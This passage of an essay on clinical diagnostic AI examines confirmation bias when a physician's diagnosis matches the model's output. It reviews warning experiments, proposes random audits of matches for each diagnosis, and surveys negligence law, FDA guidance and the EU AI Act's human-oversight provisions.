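In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested more general warnings on lay people. In their first experiment, 175 university students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a picture. An AI made suggestions, some of them systematically wrong. One group read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, another that it was right 80 percent of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

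The two descriptions mean the same thing, but students who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake when they later classified pictures without the AI. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also made participants less likely to repeat the mistake. The third experiment added a group without AI, and participants who used the AI made more errors than this group even when they had read the warning.

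A hospital could easily apply the first result by displaying a classifier's error rate instead of its accuracy. But we can learn little from the experiments about false confirmation, because the participants could see which colour was more common and so could catch the AI's mistakes by looking carefully. The emergency physician can't see the clot on her film, however carefully she looks. A warning could help her only by prompting her to seek other evidence, and if it appears with every match, she may soon stop reading it.

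Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that physicians compare the model's explanation with their own reasons. But explanations did little to improve clinicians' performance in earlier experiments, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another simulation in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice worryingly often.

### Auditing a random sample of matches

None of these safeguards measures how often a hospital's matches are wrong. The hospital could estimate this by taking a random sample of cases in which physician and model agreed and establishing what the patients had. Jongsma and Sand want physicians to monitor whether a model's accuracy declines. An audit of matches would extend this monitoring to errors that physicians share with the model.

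The sample doesn't have to be large. If a hospital checks 300 matches and 45 are wrong, the error rate is 15 percent, give or take about 4 points. If none are wrong, the true rate is probably below 1 percent.

The hospital should sample the matches for each diagnosis separately. In the earlier example of a rare disease, only 180 of the 8,200 matches were on "disease", and more than half of those were wrong. A sample of 300 from all the matches would include about seven "disease" matches. The hospital would report that nearly 99 percent of matches were right and overlook the "disease" matches, which are the most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

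The auditors need a reference standard based on evidence that neither the physician nor the model had. The hospital could call emergency department patients after 30 days, ask whether another hospital has since treated them for a clot, and check their records. This would miss clots that dissolved on their own, but it would not expose anyone to extra radiation.

If first diagnoses are recorded, an audit also lets the hospital calculate the likelihood ratio used in the threshold rule. The main evidence for this safeguard comes from breast screening, where follow-up found shared errors. A trial would be needed to show whether the safeguard leads physicians to make fewer of them.

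### What courts and regulators expect

If the emergency physician accepts a match and the patient dies of a clot, a court may have to decide whether she was negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines this area of English law. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), a physician is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court clarified that this practice must also have a logical basis. The claimant has to prove that the physician fell short of the standard and that this caused the harm.

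By this standard, a match doesn't itself determine whether the physician is at fault. If responsible colleagues would have sent the same patient home without a scan, she is probably safe from liability with or without the model. If none of them would have, the matching output doesn't excuse her. Even if many physicians began to skip scans after a match, a court could still ask whether that practice was logical. Berz notes that English courts have been willing to question a failure to use available diagnostic technology where there was a small chance of serious harm.

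Courts weigh the size of a risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the conduct. This resembles the threshold rule, although Berz stresses that it is a framework for judgement that requires no calculation. She also argues that good statistics are not enough to oblige a physician to use or follow a model. The physician's institution must also have validated and endorsed it, and the physician must have enough information to judge its outputs.

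Two further points in Berz's analysis apply to matching outputs. A court may draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep or disclose information under its control, so the hospital also has a legal reason to record the physician's first diagnosis and the model's output. A physician may have to tell a patient that the model is known to perform worse for his group, but she doesn't automatically have to tell him that it hasn't been tested on his group.

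AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician who reviews AI output as "the final filter". It warns that clinicians may scrutinise an output less thoroughly if it reinforces what they already suspect, and that people are not always consistent reviewers.

In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on a 2016 law that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on them. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The chest-film classifier remains a device because it analyses images. The guidance covers which products the agency regulates and does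 not address when a physician may accept a match.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Berz explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. She wrote when the Act was due to apply from 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

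Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't specify what counts as adequate human supervision. The powers listed in Article 14 are mainly useful to a physician who suspects that the output is wrong. When the output matches her expectation, she doesn't want to override it. The article also mentions automation bias but not confirmation bias. Manufacturers could still meet the duty in ways that help with matches, for instance by hiding the output until she has entered her own diagnosis, or by telling her how often similar matches have been wrong.
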